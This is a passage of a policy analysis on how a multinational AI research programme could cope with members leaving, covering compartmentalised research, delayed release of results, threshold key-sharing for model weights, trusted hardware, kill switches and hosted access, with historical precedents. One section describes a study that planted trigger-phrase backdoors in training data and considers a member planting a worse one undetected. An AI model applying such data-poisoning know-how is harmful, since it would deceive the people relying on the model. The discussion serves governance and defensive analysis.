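Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, measured the harm done by secrecy during the Second World War. The US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, about one in every 25. An inventor under an order could not publish or patent the invention and had no right of appeal. The office lifted almost all the orders at once on 30 November 1945.

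Applications from early in the war had therefore usually stayed secret much longer than late ones. A secrecy order delayed a patent from 1940 by about two and a half years on average, but one from 1945 by hardly any time. Gross compared secret patents with others from the same field and year, and looked at how the difference changed over the war.

For firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. Most of the gap came from inventions that people would have filed three or four years later, so secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on work without suppressing the ideas permanently. Firms that received many secrecy orders, especially small firms, also moved away from the affected fields, and the effect was still visible in the late 1950s.

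Secrecy did protect the technology. Gross took new technical words from the titles of secret patents and tracked their use in other patents and a large collection of books. Their use jumped only in 1945, when the secrecy orders ended.

Gross found no detectable fall in citations among firms that did research for the government. These contractors could get permission to share a secret invention with others who needed it, especially military suppliers. They are the closest match for the members of a treaty programme, because those members would also have a government customer and approved ways to share results. This suggests that much of the harm from secrecy would fall on universities and companies outside the programme.

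The comparison is limited, however, because Gross studied what happened to inventions after they were finished. An order stopped a firm from telling outsiders about a radar set, but the firm's own engineers could still discuss it while they built it. Compartments inside a laboratory would prevent such discussions, and citations to finished patents cannot measure the resulting harm.

### What the China Initiative cost

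More recent evidence comes from the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to early 2022. Many of its cases concerned researchers who had not disclosed Chinese funding or posts. A few months before the programme began, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, had started investigating scientists for similar reasons. Both measures made joint research riskier, though neither banned it.

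*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had co-authors in China with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2 per cent fewer papers than expected from the comparison, but citations to their work fell by about 10 per cent. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and Chinese partners. In interviews, 12 scientists described lost funding, fewer Chinese students and collaborators, and a reluctance to start projects with China.

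The Chinese partners lost too. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked mainly with Americans to those who had worked mainly with Europeans. Citations to the first group's work fell by 6 per cent, and it published about 9 per cent fewer papers in leading journals.

Aghion and colleagues also found that when Chinese researchers lost American co-authors, they lost about four times as many papers as the American share of authorship would suggest. If one of a paper's four authors was American, that share was a quarter, so the loss was about as large as if the paper had depended entirely on its American author. The loss was largest for the most productive Chinese researchers, in fields that Americans dominated, and where the American had played a leading part.

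The size of the effect is disputed. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that Li and Wang, using a similar design, found a much smaller one. *Washington’s scrutiny of Chinese and Chinese American scientists is hurting their productivity* (Lim, 2024) reported on work by Flynn and colleagues, which found damage to cooperation between the United States and China. But the same work also found that Chinese researchers who cited American science did about as well after 2018 as those who cited British science. Reading another country's papers may be easier to replace than working with its scientists.

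These studies measure the effects of suspicion as well as separation. Separation alone could do less harm in a treaty programme, whose members would know the rules in advance and would not face prosecution for following them. It could also do more, because engineers who train one model together depend on each other every day, while co-authors of a medical paper may do much of their work apart. The loss of quality is the finding most likely to apply to a treaty programme. The number of papers hardly fell, so a programme that counted only completed tasks might miss that loss.

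Even a modest slowdown could erase a programme's lead. Suppose a programme began four months ahead of open models, and compartments made its research 10 per cent slower while the open models improved at the programme's original pace. After 40 months, it would have lost the whole lead that the compartments were meant to protect, even if no member had left.

### When nobody can check the whole

Compartments can also make the work more dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that workers enriching uranium for the Manhattan Project at Oak Ridge did not know what it was for. Army officers knew roughly how much a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which lets a chain reaction start with far less uranium. Emilio Segrè, visiting from Los Alamos, found the plant storing large quantities of uranium solutions.

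Los Alamos sent Feynman to Oak Ridge to explain the danger. The people handling the material there did not know what made it dangerous, though nobody had been careless. Feynman told the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for safety unless the plant's engineers learned how the process worked. The Army agreed, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

A joint AI programme could make a similar mistake. The data team might remove instructions for making pathogens from the training text without knowing that another team planned to give the model a search tool that could find them. Each team could then pass its own safety review even though the complete system was unsafe.

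Members would also have to worry about sabotage. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted 250 documents in the training data of models with up to 13 billion weights. The models then produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained a chosen phrase. That flaw was harmless, but a member that controlled the data might try to plant a worse one. The others could not check for planted documents if the rules kept them from seeing the data.

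One reply is that independent inspectors could have full access while national teams do not. The centrifuge plants already use a limited version of this. Hibbs and Rengifo describe "gray" areas in the black boxes, for which ETC gave some classified design information to a few people at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission so they could judge whether the New Mexico plant was safe. Formal agreements governed what they received.

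AI inspectors would need to see much more than nuclear regulators do. A nuclear regulator knows fairly well which facts about a centrifuge bear on safety and can ask for those, but nobody can yet list in advance which parts of a training run will explain a model's dangerous behaviour. AI inspectors would therefore need the data, the code and the logs, and enough skill to understand them. The programme would have to recruit these inspectors from the people it most wanted as researchers.

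The inspectors would then know more than any national team, and a government that wanted the whole recipe would need to recruit only one of them. Confidentiality duties would help, but the choice of inspectors matters more. If every member sent its own inspectors, each would again have someone who knew everything, and dividing the research would have achieved little. If the programme employed inspectors who answered to no member, governments would have to accept their verdicts without being able to see the evidence.

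The members could narrow that gap by asking the inspectors precise questions, such as whether documents in the training data repeated an unusual phrase, and requiring two inspectors to answer each one separately. They could also test the finished model themselves without access to the recipe. Such tests would catch many ordinary faults, but probably not a hidden response to a phrase that only the saboteur knew.

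## Delaying the transfer of results to members

*Delayed transfer* means giving every member all of the programme's results after a fixed interval, so a departing state forfeits whatever the programme has produced but not yet shared with members. If the interval is three months and the laboratory finishes a training method in January, members receive it in April, and a state that leaves in March never receives it.

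A delay lets researchers inside the laboratory keep working together freely, so it avoids most of the harm that compartments do to the research. It works best for results that the programme can hold back as files, such as model weights and training logs. Members' scientists know a result as soon as they help to produce it, and only their secrecy duty stops them from reporting it home early. A government has little reason to press them for a result it will receive in three months anyway, but it has more reason once it plans to leave.

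Someone also has to hold the results during the delay. If the host state holds them and then leaves the programme, it keeps all the results, and the other members lose those not yet released.

### How long the delay should be

Suppose the programme is seven months ahead of its nearest rival, which is the average lead of American models over Chinese ones. With a longer delay, a departing state forfeits more, but members also receive older results.

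| Delay | Members' newest results, compared with the rival's | What a state forfeits by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months ahead | 1 month of work |
| 3 months | 4 months ahead | 3 months of work |
| 6 months | 1 month ahead | 6 months of work |
| 12 months | 5 months behind | 12 months of work, but the rival has already matched the oldest 5 |

A useful delay would be longer than one month and shorter than twelve. At one month, a state that left would lose almost nothing, and at twelve, members would pay for results that outsiders had matched five months earlier. Any delay up to seven months splits the programme's seven-month lead over outsiders into the part a state would lose by leaving, which equals the delay, and the part members already have. A delay of three or four months would split the lead about evenly.

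The programme's lead will not stay at seven months. If it shrank to four, roughly the gap between closed and open-weight models, a three-month delay would leave members only one month ahead. The programme could tie the delay to its measured lead, but members would argue over which estimate to use, and a fixed number of months is easier to check.

The programme should also release results continuously. If it released them in a batch every six months, a state could collect a batch and leave the next day.

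Members will want to know that they are getting everything they are due. On the day the programme finishes a file, it could send them the file's *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the contents. Changing the file changes the code, so each member can recalculate it when the file arrives and confirm that nobody has edited the file. The check would not reveal a result that the programme had never registered.

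### Releases during the notice period

A delay can fail completely if a state keeps receiving results after giving notice that it will leave. Suppose the delay is three months and the notice period is four. A member that gives notice on 1 September holds everything the programme had produced by 1 June. When its membership ends on 1 January, it holds everything produced by 1 October, including everything withheld when it gave notice.

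| On 1 January | If releases continued | If releases stopped on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Newest result the state holds | From 1 October | From 1 June |
| Age of that result | 3 months | 7 months |
| Lead over the rival | 4 months | None |

If releases continue, by 1 December the state will have received everything that existed on the day it gave notice, and it will receive another month of newer results before it leaves. This loophole exists whenever the notice period is at least as long as the delay, so releases must stop on the day of notice. In this example, the delay and the notice period then add up to the whole seven-month lead, and the only advantage the state keeps over its rivals is what its scientists remember.

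Stopping releases during the notice period also gives a state little reason to give notice, and it might leave without warning. The programme could excuse the state from research contributions during those months, so that giving notice had some benefit. It could also set aside the withheld results and hand them over if the state decided to stay.

No rule can stop a government from deciding to leave and then collecting releases for a year before announcing its decision, but it would still forfeit the last three months of work.

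Finke recommends the four-month notice period for a treaty limiting AI training, based on how fast a rival outside the treaty could build a data centre. If Finke had used the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site instead of the fastest completed project, the notice period would have been 12 months. Finke also assumes that members can't prevent or foresee the rival's expansion. If they monitored the world's computing power well, they would have earlier warning and could accept a longer notice period.

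The remaining members of a joint research programme need notice mainly so that they can replace what the departing state supplies. Replacement can take much longer than four months, as it did when the American-led F-35 fighter programme lost its Turkish suppliers.

### Sharing with a rival that holds back

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses game theory to model a bargain in which a leading state shares some of its discoveries and a lagging state gives up a dangerous technology in return. Game theory works out what each player would do if it anticipated the other's choices.

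The two players are states that have different amounts of AI knowledge. In each period, each chooses whether to pay for research. Research sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. After enough discoveries, one state reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that benefits that state and harms the other in every later period. Neither knows how many discoveries this will take. At the end of each period, the state with more knowledge also chooses how much of it to share.

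The leader gets the full benefit of knowledge that only it has, but sharing that knowledge halves the benefit because both sides then have it.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard starts research, the pact ends for good and they go back to competing. No court or outside power enforces this. The pact holds only if the following is true for both states:

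*value of keeping the pact ≥ value of breaking it now and competing from then on*

Each value is the sum of a state's expected payoffs over all future periods, with later periods counting for less. By keeping the pact, the leader ensures that it reaches the breakthrough first and avoids accidents caused by the laggard's research. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested knowledge without paying for research, but gives up its chance of reaching the breakthrough first.

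Whether both sides prefer the pact can depend on how far behind the laggard is. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind breaks the pact because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is two behind, both sides keep the pact. If it is three or more behind, the leader breaks the pact because it no longer fears losing. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm of losing from 4 to 1, the leader prefers competition however close the laggard is.

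A middle-sized gap is not always necessary. A state that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything if ordinary discoveries bring little benefit. If they bring a very large benefit, the two states compete whatever the size of the gap.

The model also shows why a leader might do better to share knowledge with its rival than to pay it to stay out. While the leader pays, the gap widens until the rival is too far behind to be a threat, and the leader can then stop paying. The rival foresees this and may refuse the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the rival close enough to start competing again, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing.

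Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement could require the leader to hand over all its research "up to a certain date". If that date moved forward every month, members would receive results after a fixed delay, which would determine the gap between them and the leader. A member might think it could leave and win by itself if the delay were too short, and the leading state might see little danger in ending the releases if it were too long. The pact also depends on the results already transferred remaining usable by the laggard after the pact ends. A joint programme that made its results useless to a former member would remove one of the leading state's reasons to keep its promises.

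The comparison is loose, because members of a joint programme do research together, while the laggard in the model does none. Stafford and Trager also chose the numbers to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured them for real states. But they relaxed the assumption that each side can see what the other is doing. In one version, the laggard can't observe the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one at regular intervals. The pact can still work, but it may collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, because the laggard can't tell this from cheating. Members of a joint programme would find it easier to tell the difference, since their own scientists would know whether the laboratory had made progress.

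Stafford and Trager see the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real example. The nuclear powers offered civilian technology to states that gave up the bomb, including several that American intelligence judged in 1958 to be capable of building one within a decade. Some historians doubt that Washington meant this as a trade. Stafford and Trager also acknowledge studies that found states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. A laggard may use shared knowledge for the project it promised to give up.

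### The sample bomb that China never received

According to the Chinese account in *Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* (2009), the Soviet Union promised China "a sample of an atomic bomb" and technical data for making it, apparently under an agreement of October 1957. Soviet specialists were already helping China build a nuclear industry, so the sample was the most valuable item still to come.

On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party's Central Committee refused to send China the prototype atomic bomb that Moscow had promised. Its *Letter to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (1959) said the transfer would endanger the socialist countries' efforts at arms talks in Geneva, and promised that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp if war broke out. *Between aid and restriction* (2012), by the historians Zhihua Shen and Yafeng Xia, instead attributes the refusal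 to Moscow's alarm at the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. By August 1960 the Soviet Union had recalled all its specialists from the Chinese weapons programme.

China's first test, in October 1964, came five years and four months after the letter. Withholding the sample denied China a design to copy and may have slowed its work, but nobody knows by how much. Shen and Xia conclude that Soviet aid had by then laid the foundation of China's nuclear industry. Chinese physicists also brought home experience from Dubna. China had already received enough to continue, and a state that left an AI programme after several years of releases might have as well.

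The refusal badly damaged trust. *Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth* counts it among the most important causes of the conflict between the two governments. China named its bomb project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. The Nuclear Museum describes relations as already deteriorating by then, so the letter was partly a result of distrust as well as a cause of it.

China's response resembles what happens in Stafford and Trager's model when the leader stops sharing, except that China had never agreed to give up the bomb. The Soviet Union also changed the terms after making its promise, citing its own talks with the West. An AI programme could avoid this grievance by setting the length of the delay in its treaty, applying it to every member and releasing results automatically on the due date. The leading state could still break the treaty, but it could not present a refusal to share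 as a delay.

### Turkey's undelivered F-35s

Turkey was an original partner in the F-35 stealth fighter programme, helped to pay for the aircraft's development and planned to buy 100. It also ordered Russian S-400 air defence missiles, which the United States feared would collect data on how to detect the F-35. In June 2019 the United States set a deadline of 31 July for Turkey to give up the missiles. Turkey accepted the first delivery in July, and the United States removed the country from the programme on the 17th (Marine Corps Times, 2019).

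Turkish pilots had already trained in the United States, and Turkey formally owned four finished jets there. The United States kept the jets and told all Turkish F-35 personnel to leave the country by the end of the month. Semafor's *‘At a standstill’: Türkiye’s F-35 buy faces headwinds* (2026) reports that Turkey had paid for six jets, all of them still in the United States. According to Janes, the US Air Force took eight later aircraft that Lockheed Martin had been due to build for Turkey. This had the same effect as a delayed transfer, though nobody had designed it as one, because Turkey forfeited what the programme had not yet delivered.

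Turkey kept the experience its firms had gained from making parts, including sections of the fuselage. Its pilots kept their training too, but they had no F-35s to fly.

The other members also depended on Turkey for parts. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Sets Date to Begin 'Unwinding' Turkey From F-35 Program* (2019) lists 937 parts made by Turkish suppliers, about 400 of which had no other source. American officials had spent six months preparing to replace them and planned to finish by March 2020. They expected this to cost between $500 million and $600 million, and Turkey to lose about $9 billion in work over the life of the programme. But the programme arranged to keep buying Turkish parts until about 2022, according to BloombergQuint's *F-35 Part Shortage Grows as GAO Flags Risk of Turkey’s Exit*. An AI programme that relied on one member for its training data might face a similar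 delay, and would have to keep working with a state that no longer received its results.

The Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) called the removal unfair and warned of "irreparable wounds in our strategic relations". It also complained that Washington had not answered Turkey's proposal for a working group with NATO to examine the risk from the missiles. Unlike Moscow in its dealings with China, Washington had stated its condition and deadline in advance, but it alone decided whether Turkey had met them.

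The damage to US-Turkish relations has not proved irreparable. On 1 December 2026 President Trump said that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" the S-400s and would get the F-35s, Holland and Pamuk (2026) reported in *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*. They attribute the recent improvement in relations largely to the rapport between Trump and President Erdoğan. Turkish defence ministry officials were more cautious, saying two days later only that talks would continue, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Defense officials*.

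Several obstacles remained in early December:

- **The missiles:** Turkey still had them, and neither government had named a country that would take them, as Satam (2026) noted in *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s*. Saudi Arabia denied that it was considering them. Russia must also approve any transfer, according to Semafor.
- **American law:** Congress banned F-35 transfers to Turkey in December 2019. Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026) explains that the government can waive the ban only 90 days after certifying that Turkey no longer has the S-400s, has given credible assurances that it will not reacquire them, and has bought no other Russian equipment that would put the F-35 at greater risk.
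- **Congress:** Democratic control complicates both the sale and relief from American sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *Will Democrats block Trump’s push to deliver Turkey F-35s, lift sanctions?* (2026).
- **The terms:** Turkey's defence minister wants to return to the programme and receive all 100 aircraft under the original contract, while Trump has spoken of selling Turkey jets.

For more than seven years, the prospect of the aircraft has given Turkey a reason to negotiate, but Turkey is also developing its own fighter, the Kaan, and hopes to have operational versions by 2028 or 2029. The current versions use American engines, so Washington could cut off that supply too.

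Unreleased AI results would not keep a former member interested for nearly as long. An F-35 built in 2018 is still valuable in 2026, but if rivals are seven months behind, they will match everything the programme withheld within seven months of the state's departure. After that, only newer results could attract the state back. The programme's treaty would need to set out how a former member could rejoin and which of those newer results it would then receive. Otherwise, a government that wanted to return could spend years negotiating the terms, as Turkey has.

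## Keeping model weights in joint custody

*Weight custody* is an arrangement in which no member of a joint AI programme can copy or run the joint weights alone. Members use the model but none of them has a copy of the weights, so a state that leaves has no file to keep or to promise to delete. Members could also use the newest model without waiting for a delayed transfer.

Proposals combine four designs:

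| Design | What stops one state from taking the weights | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| One guarded site | Guards, locked rooms and limits on outgoing data | Control of the site |
| Divided key | Encryption, with each member holding part of the key | Access to a machine that has already decrypted the weights |
| Protected hardware | Chips that decrypt the weights only internally | Physical possession of the chips, with enough skill and time |
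| Shared shut-off switches | Several states' power to stop the machines | A copy made beforehand, and other chips to run it |

### One guarded site

The simplest design keeps the weights in one heavily defended building. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* places them in a "weight enclave", a group of machines in a single facility that runs only approved programs. Two people must authorise critical operations on the models. The enclave's outgoing connection has a physical speed limit, so thieves who got past every other defence would still need a long time to send the weights out.

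Limiting the connection's speed can work because the weights are a large file and answers are short. For a one-terabyte model to take at least a year to leak, the connection must carry no more than about 0.25 megabits a second. That still allows roughly 5,000 words of plain text a second, enough for about 500 users receiving ten words a second each. This would be workable for a research laboratory but not for a public service covering nine countries.

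*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also favours keeping weights in a few places, such as the data centre where the model was trained. Other states would need a way to verify that the defences worked against insiders. Security that resists the most capable states could take many years to build.

Whom the weights are protected from also depends on who employs the site's guards. The American guards in Belfield's plan would defend the weights against outsiders and the other members, but not against the United States.

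### How several states can hold one key

*Encryption* scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. A state that held the whole key would control the model. *Threshold secret sharing* divides the key into shares, and at least a chosen number of holders must combine theirs to rebuild it.

The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and Canada, Japan and Germany want any two of them to be able to recover it. A computer chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each country the height of one point on it. Canada gets 10 (at *x* = 1), Japan gets 13 (at *x* = 2) and Germany gets 16 (at *x* = 3).

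Any two countries can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One country alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. To require six holders, the computer uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems also use a special form of arithmetic, so that five shares reveal nothing about the key.

This method is called Shamir's Secret Sharing, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests it for MacAskill's plan. Nine founding members would each hold a share, and two thirds of them (six) would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. The members could split either the weights or just the key. Each share is as long as the secret, so a share of a key fits on a slip of paper, while a share of a trillion-weight file would take up a terabyte.

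The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes but only one of the nine shares of the decryption key. Under the draft treaty, releasing a model's weights takes two thirds of the votes, so the United States could legally block a release. The other eight founders would still have enough shares to decrypt the weights without it. The United States might therefore demand a share that is required for decryption, but then the others could lose access to the weights if it left.

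### What happens to the key when founders leave

The table assumes that several founders leave together and that each keeps its share.

| Founders that leave | Shares still in the programme | Can the remaining members decrypt? | Can the leavers decrypt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Yes, if any six agree | No |
| 2 | 7 | Yes, if any six agree | No |
| 3 | 6 | Only if all six agree | No |
| 4 | 5 | No | No |
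| 5 | 4 | No | No |
| 6 | 3 | No | Only if all six agree |

If three of the nine founders leave, any one of the remaining six can block a request, because it still needs six approvals. Suppose each member would approve a given request nine times in ten, independently of the rest. Nine members would reach six approvals 99 per cent of the time, but six members would do so only 53 per cent of the time.

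If four states leave, neither group can open the file. The five remaining states would need one share from a departing state, and the four departing states would need two from those that remain. A departing state could then sell its share back for a high price, even though it could never have used the model alone.

The remaining members can avoid this by issuing new shares. Suppose Germany leaves the group of three. Canada and Japan choose a new line that still crosses the axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 5*x*, and their new shares are 12 and 17. Germany's old share no longer works with the new ones. Combining it with Japan's, for example, gives 19 instead of 7. But Germany's and Japan's old shares still give 7, so Canada and Japan must destroy their old shares.

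With nine founders, three leavers would need three more old shares to rebuild the key. They could not get enough if at least four of the six remaining members had destroyed theirs. This is an advantage over asking a departing state to delete a file, because the members responsible for destroying the shares want the file to stay locked. However, anyone can copy a share by hand, so a member cannot prove that it has destroyed its own. A member that was considering leaving too might secretly keep its share.

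The programme could also re-encrypt the weights under a new key. The old shares would then open only the old encrypted copies, which the programme would have to destroy. A departing state that had kept such a copy would still need six old shares to read it. Each new model could have its own key from the start, so the old shares would open only increasingly outdated models.

Issuing new shares for an existing key takes six of the old ones, so the members should issue new shares each time a state gives notice. If they kept the two-thirds rule, the threshold would be six of eight, then five of seven, four of six and four of five, and the last five members would never lose access. If four states left together without warning, the remaining five could recover the key only with a spare share, which the programme could deposit with a neutral body in advance.

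### Decrypting the weights to use them

A divided key protects a model in storage, but *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a computer must decrypt the weights to use them. Once six founders had approved a service, the decrypted weights might stay in a data centre's memory for months. If the state that controlled the building seized the machines, it would not need anyone's share of the key. Methods exist for computing on numbers that stay encrypted, but they have been far too slow for models of this size.

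A divided key is therefore most useful for models that nobody is running, such as backups or a model that the members consider too dangerous to release. It adds little protection for a model in daily use unless the machines running it can prevent their owner from accessing the weights.

### Protected hardware in the owner's hands

Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area that encrypts its memory and is meant to keep out even the computer's operator. The processor can also send a signed report identifying the program it is running, a process called *attestation*. The members could release a decryption key only to machines whose reports matched a program they had all approved.

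Several proposals would build joint control into AI chips:

- **Rules set by several states:** *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a security processor that enforces rules on the AI chip. A group of states could set the rules together, and the weights could leave one device only in a form that certain other devices could decrypt.
- **Locking during training:** *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that encrypt the weights as they train the model. Researchers could test the model, but using it elsewhere would take a key from an oversight body or from several parties jointly. This would not stop people inside the authorised site from misusing the model.
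- **Joint approval of training:** Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had signed it off, which would give each of them a veto.

All of these depend on the hardware withstanding attacks by the state that holds it. Today's products were mainly designed for companies that rent computers from a cloud provider and want to hide their data from its staff and software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one chipmaker's version, explains that customers must still trust whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the hardware. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), an attestation report gives no evidence that the host cannot tamper with the machine. A government that has decided to break with its partners may be much less deterred by damage to its reputation than a cloud company would be.

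In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access could defeat the protection in current processors. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes and proposes certificates that prove which organisation manages a machine, so that users can choose machines in well-guarded buildings. This is a sensible remedy for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, but in a joint programme the certificate might correctly name an organisation in the departing state, whose guards would then protect that state's own attack on the machine.

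Better hardware may become available. Gekker and colleagues describe a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and do all the computing inside, letting only questions in and answers out. They think a finished version is probably several years away. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance that can stop the most capable states will take between 18 months and four years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise describes a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and a version that resists such states.

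If public models catch up with the programme's in four to seven months, custody hardware that took a state a year to break would protect most of the model's commercial and military advantage. A year's protection would not be enough for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A state could also start work on breaking the hardware long before it announced its departure.

### Galileo's keys and British engineers

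Britain's exit from the European Union shows that withdrawing a key can shut a departing member out of part of a system it helped to build. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has an open signal that anyone can use and an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service, which is harder to jam and reserved for governments and other authorised users. British phones still use the open signal. But as a non-member, Britain has no access to the encrypted service and no part in Galileo's development, according to the British government's *UK involvement in the EU Space Programme*.

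Britain kept about two decades of experience in building navigation equipment for Galileo. BBC News' *UK industry bids farewell to EU's Galileo system* reports that Surrey Satellite Technology, in Guildford, assembled this equipment for all 34 "full operation" satellites. The company had also built the first test satellite, which launched in 2005 and secured the system's radio frequencies. After the last units left Guildford, technicians in the Netherlands added security parts that British workers were not allowed to handle, so Britain's experience did not include installing them.

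The UK government's *UK Space Strategy* (September 2026) still lists developing and manufacturing satellite payloads among the country's leading strengths. That expertise did not replace the service Britain had lost. Ministers set aside £92 million in 2018 to study a British navigation system, according to eoPortal's *UK GNSS Solutions*, but a working system would also have needed its own satellites and ground stations.

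Britain lost a future service more than one it already relied on. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services* that the encrypted signal was still only approaching its first operational stage in July 2026. The exclusion need not be permanent. The University of Leicester's *UK EU space cooperation for European strategic autonomy* points to Norway, a non-EU member, as a model for gaining access by accepting security rules and paying a share of the costs.

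Withdrawing keys works well for Galileo because its users need a fresh signal each time they find their position. Weights do not need refreshing, and *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) observes that revoking a device's access can cut off future keys and updates but cannot recall weights that someone has already extracted. For AI, the closest equivalent to Galileo's encrypted service is hosted access.

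### Licensed bodies in each country

Belfield's option of sending the weights to a licensed body in each member state gives up some custody, but running the model in several countries could be more efficient and give users faster answers. An international AI agency would oversee the transfers and inspect the bodies, partly to stop them from giving the model dangerous abilities through further training.

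Belfield's comparison with shipping uranium to power stations is helpful for inspections but less helpful for a state's exit. A reactor uses up its fuel, so a state that leaves will eventually need more, whereas a licensed body can run the same weights for as long as its computers work. The programme could cancel the licence, but the body would be subject to the departing state's law, and that state could order it to keep using the weights.

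The programme could bring this option closer to joint custody by sending the weights only inside sealed machines that needed a new key every week. When a state left, the programme would stop issuing keys and the machines would shut down. While the state was a member, inspectors could count the machines and check their seals, so taking one apart would risk discovery. After leaving, the state could work on the machines without inspections, and the weights would be safe only as long as the hardware resisted tampering.

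Sealed machines would also make local work harder. A hospital service could send records and get answers, but engineers who wanted to adapt the model would first need the programme to approve their training software. States that joined to build their own products might find this too restrictive.

### When the host state leaves

The hardest case is when the host state leaves, because it controls the building, the electricity and the police, and probably employs most of the guards. Forethought's plan relies on the divided key, shared kill switches and keeping half of the computing outside the United States. The key and the switches are meant to guard against American defection, such as the United States taking full control of the data centres after the project had created AGI.

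Dispersing the data centres would protect the other members from losing everything. If the United States left, they would still have half of the computing and could restart the model if they had stored encrypted copies of the weights elsewhere. But dispersal would also make the weights easier to seize, because every site that runs the model needs them decrypted. Five sites in five countries would give five governments the chance to take them.

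It is also hard to spread the training of one model across several countries. The SL5 standard requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted disks, and acknowledges that training across distant sites may prove infeasible. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread out. The programme would therefore probably train each model at one site, and the host country would have the newest weights first. Training could alternate between countries, but then at least two sites would need enough chips for a full training run.

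A kill switch that sends a "stop" signal fails if the host unplugs the cable. Chips that need regular permission to keep running, like the ones Belfield describes, would be safer because they would shut down when their permission expired if the host cut the connection. Shorter permissions would give a host less time to use seized machines, but would also make an ordinary network fault more likely to interrupt the work.

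The members would have to decide how many states it takes to stop the machines. If any one state could do it, its leader could halt a training run costing $5 million a day to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. If it took three of the nine, a host that wanted to keep seized machines running would have to persuade at least six of the other eight not to stop them.

The greatest weakness is that a kill switch stops the programme's machines but not copies of the model running elsewhere. A host with access to the decrypted weights could send them to another data centre within minutes, probably before the other governments knew. The United States, which controls most of the world's AI computing, would have plenty of other chips to run the copy on.

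The same switches would be much more effective against a small host. A country with few AI chips of its own would have a copy of the model but little working hardware to run it on once the programme's machines were disabled. The programme could therefore reduce the danger by putting its computers in such a country, but the United States would be unlikely to agree. Forethought proposes putting half of them in the United States, partly to make the plan attractive to Washington.

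MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches either. A milder version would let each founder own a fixed share of the chips and destroy that share if it thought the others were breaking the agreement. This would prevent a host from using its partners' chips, but the United States would still have all of its own.

The switches could also damage trust among members that never intended to cheat. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 argument by the researcher Lennart Heim that even allies might avoid chips that somebody else could turn off remotely. A ministry that used the joint model for essential services would want a backup outside the programme, and each member that built a backup would depend less on the joint machines.

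The other founders would have stronger leverage over the United States through the chip supply chain. MacAskill chose the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founders because they supply essential parts of it. If they stopped deliveries after an American exit, the United States could still run the copied model on the chips it had but would have trouble building the larger clusters that later models would need. A supply cutoff would work much more slowly than a kill switch, and it would also hurt the founders' own companies.

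With enough warning, the members could move the programme's assets before the host left. Iptegrity's *Ground control to Mrs May* reports that the EU decided to move a Galileo back-up site from near Southampton to Spain while Britain was still a member. Britain was negotiating its exit and still hoped for a close relationship, so it had little reason to obstruct the move. Moving a large AI data centre would take far longer, but the weights could move in minutes. On the day the host gave notice, the members could wipe the decrypted weights from its machines and restart the model in another country from an encrypted copy. That would work only if the host announced its departure before it copied the weights.

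## Giving members hosted access instead of weights

A joint AI programme can avoid many custody problems by keeping the weights in its own data centres and letting members use the model over a network. A state with hosted access has no file to copy or sealed machine to take apart, and it loses the model as soon as the operator ends its access. But the operator, or the government it obeys, can also cut off a state that wants to stay in the programme. The best evidence on this kind of cutoff is an American order of June 2026, which ended foreign access to two leading models overnight.

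### How hosted access works and how it ends

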